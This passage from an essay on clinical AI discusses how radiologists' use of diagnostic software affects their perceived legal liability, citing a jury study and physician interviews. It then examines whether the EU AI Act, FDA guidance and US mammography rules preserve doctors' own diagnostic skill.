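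Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how an AI's findings affect whether people hold a radiologist legally liable for a missed diagnosis. They gave 1,334 American adults a case about a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. For the bleed, 73% sided with the patient if the AI had spotted it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. When the researchers told participants that the software's alarms about bleeds were often false, only about half sided with the patient even though the AI had spotted the bleed.

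These jurors gave the radiologist credit for agreeing with the machine, though they didn't know whether she had read the scan first. In the earlier example of a thousand cases, the careful clinician made 85 errors. In 45 of them she overruled a correct machine, and in 40 both were wrong. The clinician who mostly deferred made 95 errors, but only 5 came from overruling a correct machine. If every error went before jurors who behaved like those in the bleed case, the careful clinician would lose about 53 cases and the deferring clinician about 49. If the jurors behaved like those in the cancer case, each clinician would lose about 61.

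The comparison is rough because the experiment covered only missed findings and most errors never lead to a lawsuit. It still suggests that fear of being sued gives clinicians little reason to check the software. The 60 patients whom the careful clinician saved from the software's errors have no grounds to sue, so juries never hear about them. Hospitals could reduce the problem by recording how often clinicians rightly overrule the software and how often its alarms are false.

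Physicians worry about following the machine as well as about rejecting it. Mansi and colleagues interviewed 19 American physicians, who imagined using an AI tool to help choose a patient's drug dose in a large hospital and saw a mock-up of its screen with several kinds of explanation. The physicians said that uncertainty about their liability would keep them from using the tool, even when they wanted to use it to help their patients and colleagues. The interviews cannot show how common this view is, but they suggest that explaining the algorithm is not enough, because physicians also want to know what their hospital and profession expect them to do with the advice.

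### Rules about skill

The AI Act comes closest to protecting clinicians' skill. Once the high-risk duties apply, hospitals will have to assign oversight of a system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not define competence as the ability to do the task without the machine, so a hospital could probably rely on its staff's qualifications and a course on the software. The physicians in Pakistan had taken such a course and still did much worse when the advice was wrong. The Omnibus has also weakened a broader duty. Organisations that use AI once had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

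The FDA mentions that some software makers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. Such a test could reveal that clinicians cannot follow an explanation, but it would assess the software during development. It would not show whether a particular doctor could still follow the explanation after five years of use.

Older rules, written without AI in mind, do more to keep doctors practicing their skills. Licensing examinations test doctors' own knowledge, but most doctors pass them early in their careers. Federal rules require American radiologists who read mammograms to interpret at least 960 every two years to stay qualified. The requirement is based on the assumption that reading mammograms maintains the skill, which was reasonable when radiologists read them unaided. They can now meet it with the software's marks on the screen for all 960. Regulators could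 restore some of the requirement's purpose by making radiologists record their own readings of a share of those mammograms before the marks appear, and by comparing those readings with the patients' later outcomes.
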